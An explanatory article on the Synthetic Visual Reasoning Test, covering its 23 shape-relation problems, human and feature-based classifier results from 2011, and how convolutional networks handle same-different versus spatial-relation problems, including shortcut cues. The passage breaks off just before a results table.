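# The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) and what it shows about relational reasoning in convolutional networks

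## What the test consists of

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) is a set of 23 image-classification problems for comparing how people and computer programs learn visual rules. Each image shows between two and six irregular closed outlines, black on white. In each problem, a hidden rule splits the images into two categories. The rule might be that the two shapes are identical, or that the small shape lies inside the large one. The learner has to find the rule from labelled examples and then sort new images.

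Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced the SVRT in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* to measure the gap between people and the image-recognition programs of the time. They looked at both accuracy and sample efficiency, which is how few training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

The SVRT resembles some older puzzles. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are widely used in intelligence testing, the solver picks the missing panel of a grid. Bongard problems, which are closer to the SVRT, show two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to describe in words what separates the groups. The SVRT also has two groups but only requires sorting images into them, so a program can take it without any language ability. In *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) classify the whole test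 under "same-different tasks", although that label fits only about half of its problems.

### Why the images are so bare

The SVRT's images measure 128 × 128 pixels, every pixel is either black or white, and the shapes are flat. Fleuret and colleagues kept the images this simple so that they could study what they called abstract reasoning by itself. With a photograph of a street, a program also has to handle shadow, texture and camera noise before it can work out how the objects relate to one another, and when it fails, it is hard to tell which difficulty was responsible.

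The SVRT also excludes familiar objects, because adults have spent years looking at chairs, leaves and faces, which gives them an advantage over any program. A randomly drawn contour has no name and no usual surroundings, so this experience helps them less. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, point out that people also have a lifetime of practice at visual reasoning in general, and using random outlines doesn't remove that advantage.

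By design, the random shapes also prevent a program from identifying the category by a single shape. If category 1 always contained a triangle, for example, a program could look for triangles and ignore the relation between the shapes. Fleuret and colleagues also equalised the average number of black pixels in the two categories, so that counting black pixels would not help. Other statistical differences remained, and one of them affects the reliability of results on problem 8, discussed below.

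### A problem as two distributions

Formally, a problem consists of two probability distributions over black-and-white images, P₁ and P₂. An image I belongs to category 1 if P₁(I) > 0 and to category 2 if P₂(I) > 0. No image has a positive probability under both.

This guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. Statisticians call the error rate of the best possible classifier the Bayes error. When the two categories are equally common, the Bayes error is

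½ Σ min(P₁(I), P₂(I)),

with the sum running over all images. At least one of the two probabilities is zero for every image, so every term is zero and so is the sum. Photographs give no such guarantee, since a blurred picture of a dog may pass equally well for a wolf. In the SVRT every mistake is the learner's own.

The distributions P₁ and P₂ are implemented as computer programs, each of which generates one image per run. An experimenter can therefore make as many independent examples as needed, and can train the same learner on ten, a thousand or a million images. Memorising the shapes in the training images is of little use, because new images will contain different ones.

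Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, describe how the program makes its shapes. When a rule calls for identical shapes, the program draws one random outline and copies it pixel by pixel, then rescales or rotates the copy if the rule requires it. When a rule calls for different shapes, it draws each one separately at random. Two independent draws hardly ever look alike, so the images contain exact copies and plainly different shapes, with almost no near misses. Stabinger and colleagues consider this a weakness because a learner might do well using a few rough local traits, such as the number of sharp corners, without ever comparing the whole outlines. They show "different" images from problem 1 that a network with over 90% accuracy got wrong; in one of them, both shapes happen to have three sharp corners. Their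 explanation is plausible, but it is an impression from a handful of pictures.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) also argue in *Not-So-CLEVR* that the generator draws closed curves in an ad hoc way. As a result, nobody can calculate how much variety a given problem contains, and a problem may be hard as much because of the drawing settings as because of the rule.

### The 23 rules

The supplement to the 2011 paper gives a short description and sample images for each problem. The table restates the rules, and its last column lists the family to which later researchers assign each problem. These families are explained below.

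| Problem | Shapes in each image | What distinguishes category 1 | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The shapes are identical except for position | Same-different |
| 2 | 2, the small one inside the large one | The small shape sits near the middle; in category 2 it sits near the edge | Spatial-relation |
| 3 | 4 of similar size | Three shapes touch; in category 2 they form two touching pairs | Spatial-relation |
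| 4 | 2, one large and one small | The small shape is inside the large one; in category 2 it is outside | Spatial-relation |
| 5 | 4 | There are two identical pairs; in category 2 all four differ | Same-different |
| 6 | 4, in two identical pairs | The distance between partners is equal in both pairs | Same-different, mixed with distance |
| 7 | 6 | There are three identical pairs; in category 2, two identical triplets | Same-different |
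| 8 | 2, one large and one small | The small shape is inside the large one and is a scaled copy of it | Spatial-relation, mixed with sameness |
| 9 | 3 in a line, one large and two small | The large shape is in the middle; in category 2 it is at one end | Spatial-relation |
| 10 | 4, all identical | The shapes form a square | Spatial-relation |
| 11 | 2 of different sizes | The shapes touch | Spatial-relation |
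| 12 | 3, one large and two small | The small shapes are nearer to each other than to the large one | Spatial-relation |
| 13 | 4: two identical small, two identical large | The shapes form two small-and-large groups, one an exact shifted copy of the other | Disputed |
| 14 | 3, all identical | The shapes lie on a line | Spatial-relation |
| 15 | 4 of equal size, at the corners of a square | All four are identical | Disputed |
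| 16 | 6, all identical | Three shapes are the mirror image of the other three across the vertical midline | Same-different |
| 17 | 4, three of them identical | The three identical shapes are all equally far from the odd one | Same-different, mixed with distance |
| 18 | 6, all identical | The shapes form three pairs, each placed symmetrically about the vertical midline | Spatial-relation |
| 19 | 2 of different sizes | One is a scaled copy of the other | Same-different |
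| 20 | 2 | One is the mirror image of the other | Same-different |
| 21 | 2 | One is a scaled and turned copy of the other | Same-different |
| 22 | 3 in a line | All three are identical | Same-different |
| 23 | 3, one large and two small | The small shapes are both inside the large one or both outside it | Spatial-relation |

Researchers use Problem 1 most often. Each image contains two outlines at random positions. In category 1, the outlines have the same shape, size and orientation, while in category 2 they are unrelated. The particular shapes don't affect the answer.

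In problem 4, the learner has to decide whether a big shape surrounds a small one, and can ignore the details of both outlines. Problem 9 also requires comparing sizes, because the learner has to find the largest of three shapes in a row before checking whether it is in the middle.

Problem 20 is another comparison task, but a harder one. In category 1, each shape is the reflection of the other across the perpendicular bisector of the line joining their centres. The direction of this mirror line depends on where the shapes lie, so it changes from image to image, and a learner that recognises only left-right symmetry will miss most cases.

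In problem 21, one shape can be a moved, resized and rotated copy of the other. The two outlines may then share no stretch of pixels, and a learner would have to find the right size and angle before checking the match directly. People had trouble with this problem too in the 2011 experiment.

### Two families of rules

Later work divides the problems into same-different and spatial-relation problems, a division that came from researchers who tested neural networks. Fleuret and colleagues had linked the rules to the Gestalt principles of perception, such as proximity, similarity, symmetry and inclusion, and in their results they grouped problems only by how difficult they were for a program. Stabinger and two colleagues suggested the later division in 2016, and Kim and colleagues made it explicit in 2018, using the wording of the 2011 descriptions. Kim and colleagues classed problems described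 with words like "same" or "identical" as same-different problems, and those with phrases like "next to" or "touching" as spatial-relation problems. They gave one problem, which they did not name, its own colour because it needed both kinds of judgement.

The wording of a problem's description is a rough guide to its type. The descriptions of problems 10, 14 and 18 all contain the word "identical", but the shapes in those problems are identical in both categories and only their placement differs. Problems should be classified by the property that changes between category 1 and category 2. By that criterion, problem 16 is a same-different problem, though an unusual one. Every image has six copies of one shape in a symmetrical layout, and the category depends on whether the copies on one side are flipped or only shifted.

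Even so, researchers do not agree on how to classify every problem. Stabinger and colleagues classify problem 15 as same-different and problem 13 as spatial. The doctoral thesis *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) does the reverse. The two lists agree on the other 21 problems.

Both readings of problem 13 are defensible. Every image contains two identical small shapes and two identical large ones, so the category depends on where the shapes lie, but the rule is whether two groups are copies of each other. Problem 15 looks like a test of sameness, but *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning* (Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues, 2021), which regrouped the problems by how easily networks learned them, grouped it with the spatial ones. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues speculate that the networks used a shortcut,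 meaning a statistical cue that separates the categories without the intended rule. On their account, four identical shapes at the corners of a square form a square outline, whereas four different ones form something closer to a trapezoid, and a network could classify that outline without comparing any shapes.

Problems 6 and 17 combine same-different and spatial rules. In problem 6, the learner has to match the shapes into pairs, measure the distance within each pair, and compare those distances. In problem 17, it has to find the odd shape among four and check whether the other three are equally far from it. According to Vaishnav and colleagues, the 2018 classification treated both problems as spatial. Later lists put them with the same-different problems because a learner has to match the shapes to know which distances to measure.

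Problem 8 is also mixed, although most authors classify it as spatial. According to the supplement, the small shape in a category 1 image must lie inside the large one and be a scaled copy of it, and an image that fails either condition belongs to category 2. In the main text, however, Fleuret and colleagues describe the problem as one of enclosure alone, and they report that a simple threshold on how widely the black pixels spread separates the categories with an error of only 9%. Both descriptions can be right only if few category 2 images show a different shape inside the large one, because a measure of spread can hardly distinguish such images from category 1. If they made up half of category 2, and both categories were equally common, the error would be about 25%. An error of 9% means they make up at most about 18% of category 2. A learner that cannot tell whether two shapes are the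 same can therefore reach about 91% accuracy on problem 8, so a high score is weak evidence that it has learned the whole rule.

### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label

Most of the machine results on the SVRT come from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard tool for classifying images during the 2010s. A network of this kind consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

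y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone.

Each unit in the first layer takes a small patch of pixels as input, perhaps 4 × 4, and its 16 weights form a filter. A filter with positive weights in its upper half and negative weights in its lower half, for example, gives a large output wherever a bright area lies above a dark one. The network applies the same filter at every position in the image, an operation called convolution, to produce a map of where that edge occurs. Other filters produce maps of other patterns.

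The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and can pick out combinations of edges, such as corners. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by summarising each small neighbourhood in one number. With each step, a unit depends on a larger part of the original image. In the last few layers, each unit connects to all the outputs of the layer before it. These layers produce a score for each of the two categories, and the network's answer is the category with the higher score. Researchers call such a network feedforward because information passes through it once, from pixels to scores. In a system with feedback, later stages also influence earlier ones.

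Training sets the network's weights automatically. The network classifies labelled images, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the right answers, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many repetitions, this process adapts the filters to the task.

More layers allow more complex computations, but for years simply stacking them made networks harder to train. A residual network (ResNet) reduces this problem with connections that skip layers. If a group of layers computes F(x) from its input x, the group passes on F(x) + x. When changing the input wouldn't help, the layers can output zero and x passes through unchanged. Many SVRT studies use ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and about 23 million adjustable weights.

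Researchers often start with a pretrained network, one already trained on another task, usually sorting the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Funke and colleagues began their SVRT experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained this way. Stabinger and colleagues found that a pretrained network learned faster than one that started from random weights, even though SVRT's outlines on a white background look very different from photographs.

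### Why comparing two regions is a different task

A filter can detect edges because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, but no particular visual pattern marks two things as the same. In Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* (2021), Matthew Ricci, who co-wrote the 2018 study, described sameness as the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

A classifier cannot reliably tell whether two shapes are the same by scoring the left and right shapes separately, adding the scores, and answering "same" if the total exceeds a threshold. Take two different shapes, A and B. For the classifier to be right about the pairs (A, A) and (B, B), both totals must exceed the threshold. The pairs (A, B) and (B, A) contain the same four scores between them, so their totals add up to the same amount, and at least one must also exceed the threshold. The classifier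 will wrongly call that pair "same", whatever scores it uses. To succeed, a classifier has to compute something from both shapes jointly.

Convolutional networks can do this because their later layers combine information from distant parts of the image. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, propose that the networks use "subtraction templates", which are filters with one positive region and one negative region. When identical shapes fall on the two regions, their contributions cancel, so a total near zero indicates a match.

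A template fits only one arrangement of the two shapes. If the second shape lies 40 pixels to the right of the first, the template's negative region must also lie 40 pixels to the right; a shape 60 pixels below requires another template. If each shape fills a square of 30 × 30 pixels in an SVRT image, there are roughly 17,700 offsets at which the two squares do not overlap, counting each pair of opposite offsets once. Some tolerance for small shifts would reduce the number of templates a network needs, but the number still grows quickly with the size of the image. Ricci and colleagues proposed the template idea as a hypothesis to explain their training results, and did not find the templates by looking inside a network.

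Stabinger and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive psychology to explain why spatial relations are easier for networks than sameness. A perceptual concept, such as "tree", groups things that look alike and can apply to a single thing. A relational concept needs at least two things to compare. "Inside" is relational by definition, but a small blob surrounded by a contour has a typical appearance whatever the exact outlines, and a network can learn that appearance as it would learn the look of a tree, whereas "same" has no typical appearance to learn.

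### Using the generator, and two kinds of test

The code that generates the images is public. A user specifies a problem number and the labels, and the program produces new images. Researchers normally train a separate network on each problem. They choose how many images to use, so results from different papers are not always comparable. Kim and colleagues made two million images per problem and used half for training and half for testing. Vaishnav and colleagues trained on sets of 500 to 120,000 images, split equally between the two categories, and enlarged the images to 256 × 256 pixels. They made another 40,000 images per problem to decide when to stop training, and 40,000 more for the final test.

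With two equally common categories, guessing gives 50% accuracy, the chance level. On a test set of 40,000 images, the standard error of a guesser's score is about a quarter of a percentage point, so a score of 51% would be four standard errors above chance. But that score would not indicate that the network had learned the rule, so the size of a score matters more here than its statistical significance.

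An in-distribution test uses new images from the generator that made the training images. It shows whether a network has learned more than the particular images it trained on. It cannot expose a shortcut, because any cue the generator leaves in the training images is also in the test images. An out-of-distribution test keeps the rule but changes how the images look, for instance by drawing the shapes with thicker lines.

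Funke and colleagues give an example of the difference, using a task outside the SVRT. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect whether an image contained a closed contour, and it scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind. They then tested it on 15 altered versions without further training. The network did well on several, including curved contours, but fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 × 33 pixels, still scored close to 90% on the original images, although following a whole contour would seem to require a view of all of it. This network relied on a local cue, since a loose end on a short line usually meant an open contour in the training images.

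The most common out-of-distribution test for the SVRT uses problem 1. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, cognitive scientists at the University of Bristol, built 13 test sets with shapes that differ markedly from the original outlines. *Mind the GAP* (2024) uses these sets, with 11,200 images in each, to test a network trained only on ordinary SVRT images. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same scheme to four tasks built from SVRT shapes, again with 13 altered sets.

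A network that passes such a test on many kinds of shape has probably learned something close to the rule. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network could be able to compare shapes and still fail if its early filters, tuned to thin black lines, distort thick ones. Funke and colleagues likewise say that the failures in their own contour experiment suggest that the network solves the task differently from people, but do not prove that it lacks the concept.

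## People and feature-based classifiers in the 2011 experiment

Fleuret and colleagues gave all 23 problems to 20 people and to two learning programs. Both programs learned from measurements that the researchers had chosen by hand, such as the number of black pixels in part of the image, and neither was a convolutional network. Hand-chosen measurements were still common in image classification in 2011. The paper's supplement lists every participant's result and every error rate.

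### How people learned the rules

The participants were members of the Johns Hopkins University community aged 18 to 21, and each had an hour for the whole test. The problems came in random order, except that every second participant got the previous participant's order in reverse.

In each problem, one image at a time appeared at the top of the screen. The participant pressed one of two keys to sort it, with no time limit, and then saw the word "Correct!" or "Incorrect". The image then moved to a box at the lower left or lower right, depending on its true category, and stayed there. By the tenth image, a participant could look over nine sorted examples instead of having to remember them.

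Participants passed a problem by sorting seven images in a row correctly, and failed if they saw 35 images without doing so. Twenty people each tried 23 problems, and 397 of the 460 attempts succeeded. Fleuret and colleagues report that people saw an average of 6.27 images before learning a rule. This average weights each problem equally; the average over the 397 successful attempts is 5.6. Both averages leave out at least part of the final run of seven, so a typical successful participant saw about a dozen images per problem.

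Four problems account for 37 of the 63 failures. Problem 6, which requires comparing the distances within two pairs of shapes, was the hardest. Twelve of the 20 participants failed it, and those who passed needed 16.6 images on average. (The supplement gives this as 12 "of the 23 participants", but 23 is the number of problems.) Nine people failed problem 16, nine failed problem 17 and seven failed problem 21. Nobody failed problems 2, 3, 4, 8, 11, 22 or 23. One participant passed every problem, and another failed 12, almost a fifth of all the failures.

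These conditions favoured the participants in some ways. Participants could practise on earlier problems, whereas the programs started afresh on each one. Fleuret and colleagues also say it is unclear whether young children would do as well, or whether adults would if they saw each image only briefly or could not look back at earlier images. Later studies of people, discussed below, address some of these questions.

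### How much a pass proves

Someone who presses keys at random will occasionally get seven in a row. The 2011 paper does not report how often this would happen, so the calculation here is an addition to it. Let P(n) be the chance that a guesser has completed a run of seven by image n. The chance of getting the first seven right is (1/2)⁷, so P(7) = 1/128. For the first run to end on a later image n, the last seven answers must be right, the one before them must be wrong, and there must be no earlier run. This gives

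P(n) = P(n − 1) + (1 − P(n − 8)) / 256,

where P(n) is zero for n below 7. Working up to the limit of 35 images gives P(35) = 0.113, or about 11%.

Lucky guesses have little effect on the overall results. If everyone who had not found the rule was guessing, about 89% of them would fail, so the 63 failures would mean that about eight of the 397 passes were luck.

Partial rules are a bigger problem. By the same method, a participant using a cue that is right 80% of the time would pass about 89% of the time, and one whose cue is right 91% of the time would almost always pass. A participant who passes has therefore found a rule that works well, but not necessarily the one the designers intended.

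It also means the human and machine results are on different scales. A program with 80% accuracy has an error rate of 20%, but under the human procedure it would usually count as having solved the problem. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *25 years of CNNs*, convert the human results into accuracies by giving each person who passed a score of 100% and each who failed 50%. On problem 6, for example, 8 people passed and 12 failed, which gives (8 + 12/2)/20 = 70%. The conversion is rough because it treats every pass as complete understanding and every failure as pure guessing.

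### The two programs and their features

The first program used boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one. Each weak classifier was a "stump", which compares a single measurement with a threshold and votes for a category. A stump might vote for category 1 whenever a certain rectangle contains more than 40 black pixels. The program adds up the votes,

score(I) = α₁h₁(I) + α₂h₂(I) + … + α₁₀₀₀h₁₀₀₀(I),

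where each vote h is +1 or −1 and each α is a weight, and the sign of the total decides the category. Training adds one stump at a time and puts more emphasis on the images that the existing stumps get wrong. For each new stump, the program considered 100 randomly chosen measurements.

The second program was a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. It measured similarity with a Gaussian function, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where x and x′ are the lists of measurements for two images. The value is 1 for identical lists and falls towards zero as the differences between them grow.

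Researchers call such measurements features. Fleuret and colleagues tested three groups, each of which included the one before:

- Group 1 counted black pixels in many rectangles of different sizes and positions.
- Group 2 added statistics about edges, such as how many run in a given direction.
- Group 3 added Fourier and wavelet coefficients. A Fourier coefficient measures how well an image matches a wave pattern with a particular spacing and direction, and a wavelet coefficient does something similar for one part of the image.

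None of these features was designed for the SVRT. The researchers trained both programs on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images per problem.

### Exact copies were easy and altered copies were hard

With 10 training images, both programs were close to guessing on every problem, although people had usually found the rule by then. With 10,000 images and the richest features, boosting had an error rate below 10% on 11 problems, between 10% and 25% on another five, and above 25% on the other seven: 9, 14, 17, 19, 20, 21 and 23. The paper's text gives the number above 25% as six, perhaps because the error rate on problem 23 was only 25.1%.

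The table compares people with boosting on some of the problems. The error rates are for boosting trained on 10,000 images, and the average number of images includes only the people who passed.

| Problem | What the learner has to detect | People who failed, of 20 | Images before learning | Boosting error, group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two identical shapes | 1 | 3.3 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
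| 22 | Three identical shapes | 0 | 4.4 | 35.7% | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| 16 | Mirroring across the image's midline | 9 | 12.5 | 30.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| 20 | Mirroring across a line that moves | 1 | 6.1 | 42.2% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| 19 | A scaled copy | 1 | 5.0 | 49.2% | 39.7% | 38.7% |
| 21 | A scaled and turned copy | 7 | 13.1 | 48.9% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| 6 | Equal distances within two pairs | 12 | 16.6 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
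| 4 | A small shape inside a large one | 0 | 2.6 | 7.4% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| 9 | The largest of three shapes in the middle | 3 | 5.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |

Boosting's error rates on same-different problems varied widely, from zero on problem 16 and 1.6% on problem 1 to 49.6% on problem 21. It did much worse on problem 9, a spatial-relation problem, than on problem 1. The order of difficulty was different for people. Nearly half of them failed problem 16, which boosting solved perfectly, and only one failed problem 19, where boosting was wrong almost 40% of the time.

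The averages for the two families are fairly close. In the grouping that Stabinger and colleagues used in 2016, boosting averages 81% accuracy on problems that require comparing shapes and 86% on the others, while people average 90% and 97%. (In their later review, Stabinger and colleagues list boosting at 67% on problem 13. That matches its score with group 1; with group 3 it reached 90%.)

The difficulty of some problems also depended on the method. Boosting was better overall, but with the simplest features (group 1), the SVM had the lower error rate on 14 of the 23 problems. On problem 14, where the task is to tell whether three shapes lie on a line, the SVM's error with these features was 14.5%, against 26.0% for boosting. Only problems 19, 20 and 21 stayed above 25% error at 10,000 images in all six combinations of program and feature group. In these problems, one shape is an altered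 copy of the other: resized in problem 19, reflected in problem 20, and both resized and turned in problem 21. The programs had no reliable way to match shapes after such changes, though a ResNet-50 has since exceeded 90% accuracy on all three problems.

The supplement's tables do not support the paper's statement that performance "strictly increases" as the features become richer. On nine problems, boosting had a slightly higher error rate with group 3 than with group 1. Six of the nine are spatial-relation problems, and two more, problems 6 and 17, involve comparing distances. One likely reason is that boosting tried only 100 randomly chosen features for each stump, so adding irrelevant features made it less likely to try the useful ones.

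### Why Fourier features reveal copies and symmetry

Fourier features help with exact copies because two identical shapes produce a regular pattern of interference. Suppose an image is N pixels wide and contains a shape and an exact copy d pixels to its right. If |S(u)| is the strength of the wave with u cycles across the image in the first shape alone, its strength in the whole image is

2 |S(u)| · |cos(πud/N)|.

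The cosine factor is zero at regular intervals, whatever the shape. In an image 128 pixels wide with the copy 32 pixels away, the waves with 2, 6, 10, etc. cycles disappear. Two different shapes cancel a wave only if they happen to contain it with equal strength and opposite phase, so they don't produce these regular gaps.

The gaps move when the distance between the shapes changes, so no single coefficient can show whether the shapes match. But boosting can combine weak evidence from hundreds of coefficients, which is probably how it reached 1.6% error on problem 1. The cancellation also requires one shape to be an exact copy of the other. Enlarging a shape changes the spacing of its waves, and turning it changes their direction, so the two shapes no longer cancel at regular intervals. This fits the poor results on problems 19 and 21.

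A later experiment shows the same divide. Bohn, Hu and Ling (2019), in *Few-Shot Abstract Visual Reasoning With Spectral Features*, gave neural networks a filtered version of each image's Fourier amplitudes instead of the image itself. After 10 training images, one network scored 99.9% on problem 1 and 98.7% on problem 15, but only 50% to 57% on problems 19, 20 and 21. On the raw images, the same kind of network scored at chance on the same-different problems.

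Symmetry is even easier to detect. The test is the sum of sin(2πux/N) over all the black pixels, where x is a pixel's horizontal position measured from the midline of the image. If the image is symmetric about the midline, every black pixel at x has a partner at −x and their sines cancel, so the sum is exactly zero for every frequency u. In category 2 of problem 16, the shapes on one side are shifted copies rather than reflections, so the sum is generally not zero.

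Two stumps, with thresholds just above and just below zero, are enough to exploit this. Boosting with group 3 had a 3.6% error on problem 16 after training on 100 images and made no test errors after 1,000. Fleuret and colleagues attribute this result to the Fourier features, because the same program did worse without them. The method fails on problem 20, where the mirror line changes from image to image and no fixed set of sums cancels.

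### One threshold for problem 8

Fleuret and colleagues equalised the average number of black pixels but found that "many 'tells' slipped through". Their main example is problem 8, where a threshold on the variance of the black pixels (their average squared distance from their centre) gives the 9% error mentioned earlier. The variance is usually larger in category 2, where most of the small shapes lie outside the large one.

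The reason is clear if the variance is split into two parts. If a fraction m of the black pixels belongs to the small shape, and the centres of the two shapes are a distance D apart, then

total variance = average variance within the shapes + m(1 − m)D².

For two circular outlines with radii of 30 and 12 pixels, the first term is about 684 wherever the circles are. When the small circle is inside the large one, D is at most 18 and the total is at most 750. When it is outside, D is at least 42 and the total is at least 1,044. Any threshold between 750 and 1,044 therefore separates the two cases. Real SVRT shapes vary in size and outline, which makes the gap less clear, and the threshold also misses the mismatched inner shapes discussed earlier.

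Judging by the results in the supplement, the full programs seem to have learned little more than this about problem 8. Boosting with 1,000 stumps, 10,000 training images and the richest features had an error of 9.9%, slightly worse than the single threshold. The best of the six combinations, the SVM with group 1, had an error of 8.5%. A program that could also check whether the inner shape was a scaled copy of the outer one should have done much better.

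Stabinger and colleagues found similar evidence in 2016 for LeNet, an early convolutional network. They changed problem 8 so that the two shapes in every image matched, which made comparing them useless. LeNet scored 95% on this version and 94% on the original. The two classes still differed in whether one shape was inside the other, so the network may have learned that part of the rule, but it gained nothing from comparing the shapes.

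Fleuret and colleagues say that the same trick works on several other problems, and that similar cues reveal symmetry about a central axis. In symmetric images, the black pixels are more dispersed horizontally and more peaked vertically.

### Reading a high score

These cues matter for every later result on the SVRT because an in-distribution test cannot show whether a network relies on them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The stars and moons also differed in size, so a network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, and new images of the same kind could not show which one it used. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to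 other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position.

A practical check on a network's score is to compare it with that of a very limited program on the same images, and the 2011 tables include such a program. With 10,000 training images and only the pixel counts of group 1, the SVM had an error below 10% on eight problems (2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 18), all usually classed as spatial-relation problems. On problem 2, where a small shape lies near the middle or near the edge of a large one, its error was below 1%. A convolutional network's score of 99% on problem 2 is therefore little evidence that it has a general grasp of what it means to be central. A high score on problem 21 is harder to attribute to simple cues, because no combination of features and program did better than chance there in 2011, though this rules out only the cues that these programs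 could use.

Designers of newer tests use the same kind of check. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend training a model on part of a visual test without the images, then scoring it on the rest. They tried this on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of spaces in videos. A model given only the text scored 24.7% before training and 42.7% after, so it had learned patterns in the questions and answers that don't depend on the videos.

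Another approach is to ask solvers to state the rule, which the 2011 scoring did not require of people and could not require of the programs. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. When OpenAI's o3 model received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify the rules given with another 19% of people's correct answers. When o3 received the grids as images, counting correct grids instead underestimated how often it found the intended rule. It stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

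## Training networks on each problem

Researchers began training convolutional networks on the SVRT in the mid-2010s. On in-distribution tests, the first networks learned most of the spatial-relation problems but stayed near chance on most same-different problems, even after a million training images. By 2019, a deeper network had passed 90% accuracy on all 23 problems.

### LeNet and GoogLeNet

In 2016, Stabinger and colleagues compared LeNet, a 1989 network with about 61,000 adjustable weights, with GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with about 7 million. LeNet started with random weights, and GoogLeNet with weights from ImageNet. The researchers trained both networks on 20,000 images per category and tested them on another 10,000 per category. They left out problems 3, 11 and 13 because they could not generate those images at the right size.

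GoogLeNet, the newer network, averaged 76% overall, compared with 77% for LeNet and 83% for boosting in 2011. Both networks did well on the eight problems that don't require comparing shapes, where LeNet averaged 95% and GoogLeNet nearly 100%. But on problems 1, 5, 7, 15, 19, 20, 21 and 22, which do require it, GoogLeNet scored 50% or 51% and LeNet between 51% and 59%.

Even the spatial-relation problems took many training images. To exceed 99% accuracy, GoogLeNet needed about 400 images on problem 2, about 4,000 on problems 4, 9, 10, 18 and 23, and about 40,000, the whole training set, on problems 12 and 14. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations in Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test* (2019) mentions an even earlier attempt, by Ellis and colleagues in 2015. Their convolutional network trained on 2,000 images and also did worse than people on several problems.

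A few high scores did not fit the split. LeNet reached 98% on problem 16, where GoogLeNet scored 50%. LeNet's images were 64 × 64 pixels, half the width of the originals, and Stabinger and colleagues suspected that drawing the shapes so small had left a pattern that revealed the correct answer. When they retrained LeNet on 128 × 128 pixel images, its accuracy fell to 50%.

GoogLeNet also scored 86% on problem 6 and 95% on problem 17, although both rules involve matching shapes before comparing distances. As they had with problem 8, Stabinger and colleagues retrained the networks on versions in which all the shapes matched. Accuracy barely changed, with LeNet, for example, going from 76% to 75% on problem 6. The researchers concluded that the networks were using an accidental pattern in the images.

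In problems 6 and 17, the positions of the shapes almost determine the answer. Four shapes can form two pairs in only three ways. In category 1 of problem 6, at least one of these pairings has the same distance between the shapes in each pair. If the generator otherwise places the shapes at random, this will rarely happen in category 2. In problem 17, a network can check whether any of the four shapes is equally far from the other three. Neither method requires knowing which shapes match, so a network could score well by comparing distances and ignoring the outlines.

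### Nine small networks and a million images

Kim and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the earlier failures might be due to poorly chosen settings, since each study had tried only one or two networks. They trained nine networks on every problem, with a million training images each time. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers, and the filters in the first layer measured 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 pixels. Three fully connected layers of 1,024 units followed the convolutional layers. Kim and colleagues reported the best of the nine scores for each problem.

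Stabinger and colleagues later read these scores off the published graph. Scores ranged from 56% to 76% on nine same-different problems (1, 5, 7, 15, 16, 19, 20, 21 and 22) and from 86% to 100% on the other 14, including 6 and 17. The lowest were 56% on problem 20 and 57% on problem 7. Ricci and colleagues note that people had learned problem 20 from about six images.

On the spatial-relation problems, the best and worst of the nine networks differed by less than 10 percentage points. On the same-different problems, the deeper networks did significantly better than the shallower ones. Kim and colleagues took this to mean that same-different problems require more capacity.

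These networks were shallow but not especially small. Stabinger and colleagues list them as having a few tens of thousands of weights, but that count can't include the three fully connected layers. The connections among those layers alone require 2 × 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about 2.1 million, roughly 35 times as many as in all of LeNet.

The same architectures have since had more success. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) revisited them using problem 1 and nine variants with other shapes, such as arrows and irregular polygons. It reports that they can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning tasks instead of one large one. The 2018 scores therefore show only how well these networks learned under one training method.

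### Deeper networks on the hardest problems

In *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (2021), Messina, Amato and colleagues extended experiments they had begun in 2019. They focused on problems 1, 5, 20 and 21, which they considered the hardest based on the 2018 study. Each network started with random weights and trained on 400,000 images of one problem. The table shows the accuracy of some of these networks on 100,000 test images.

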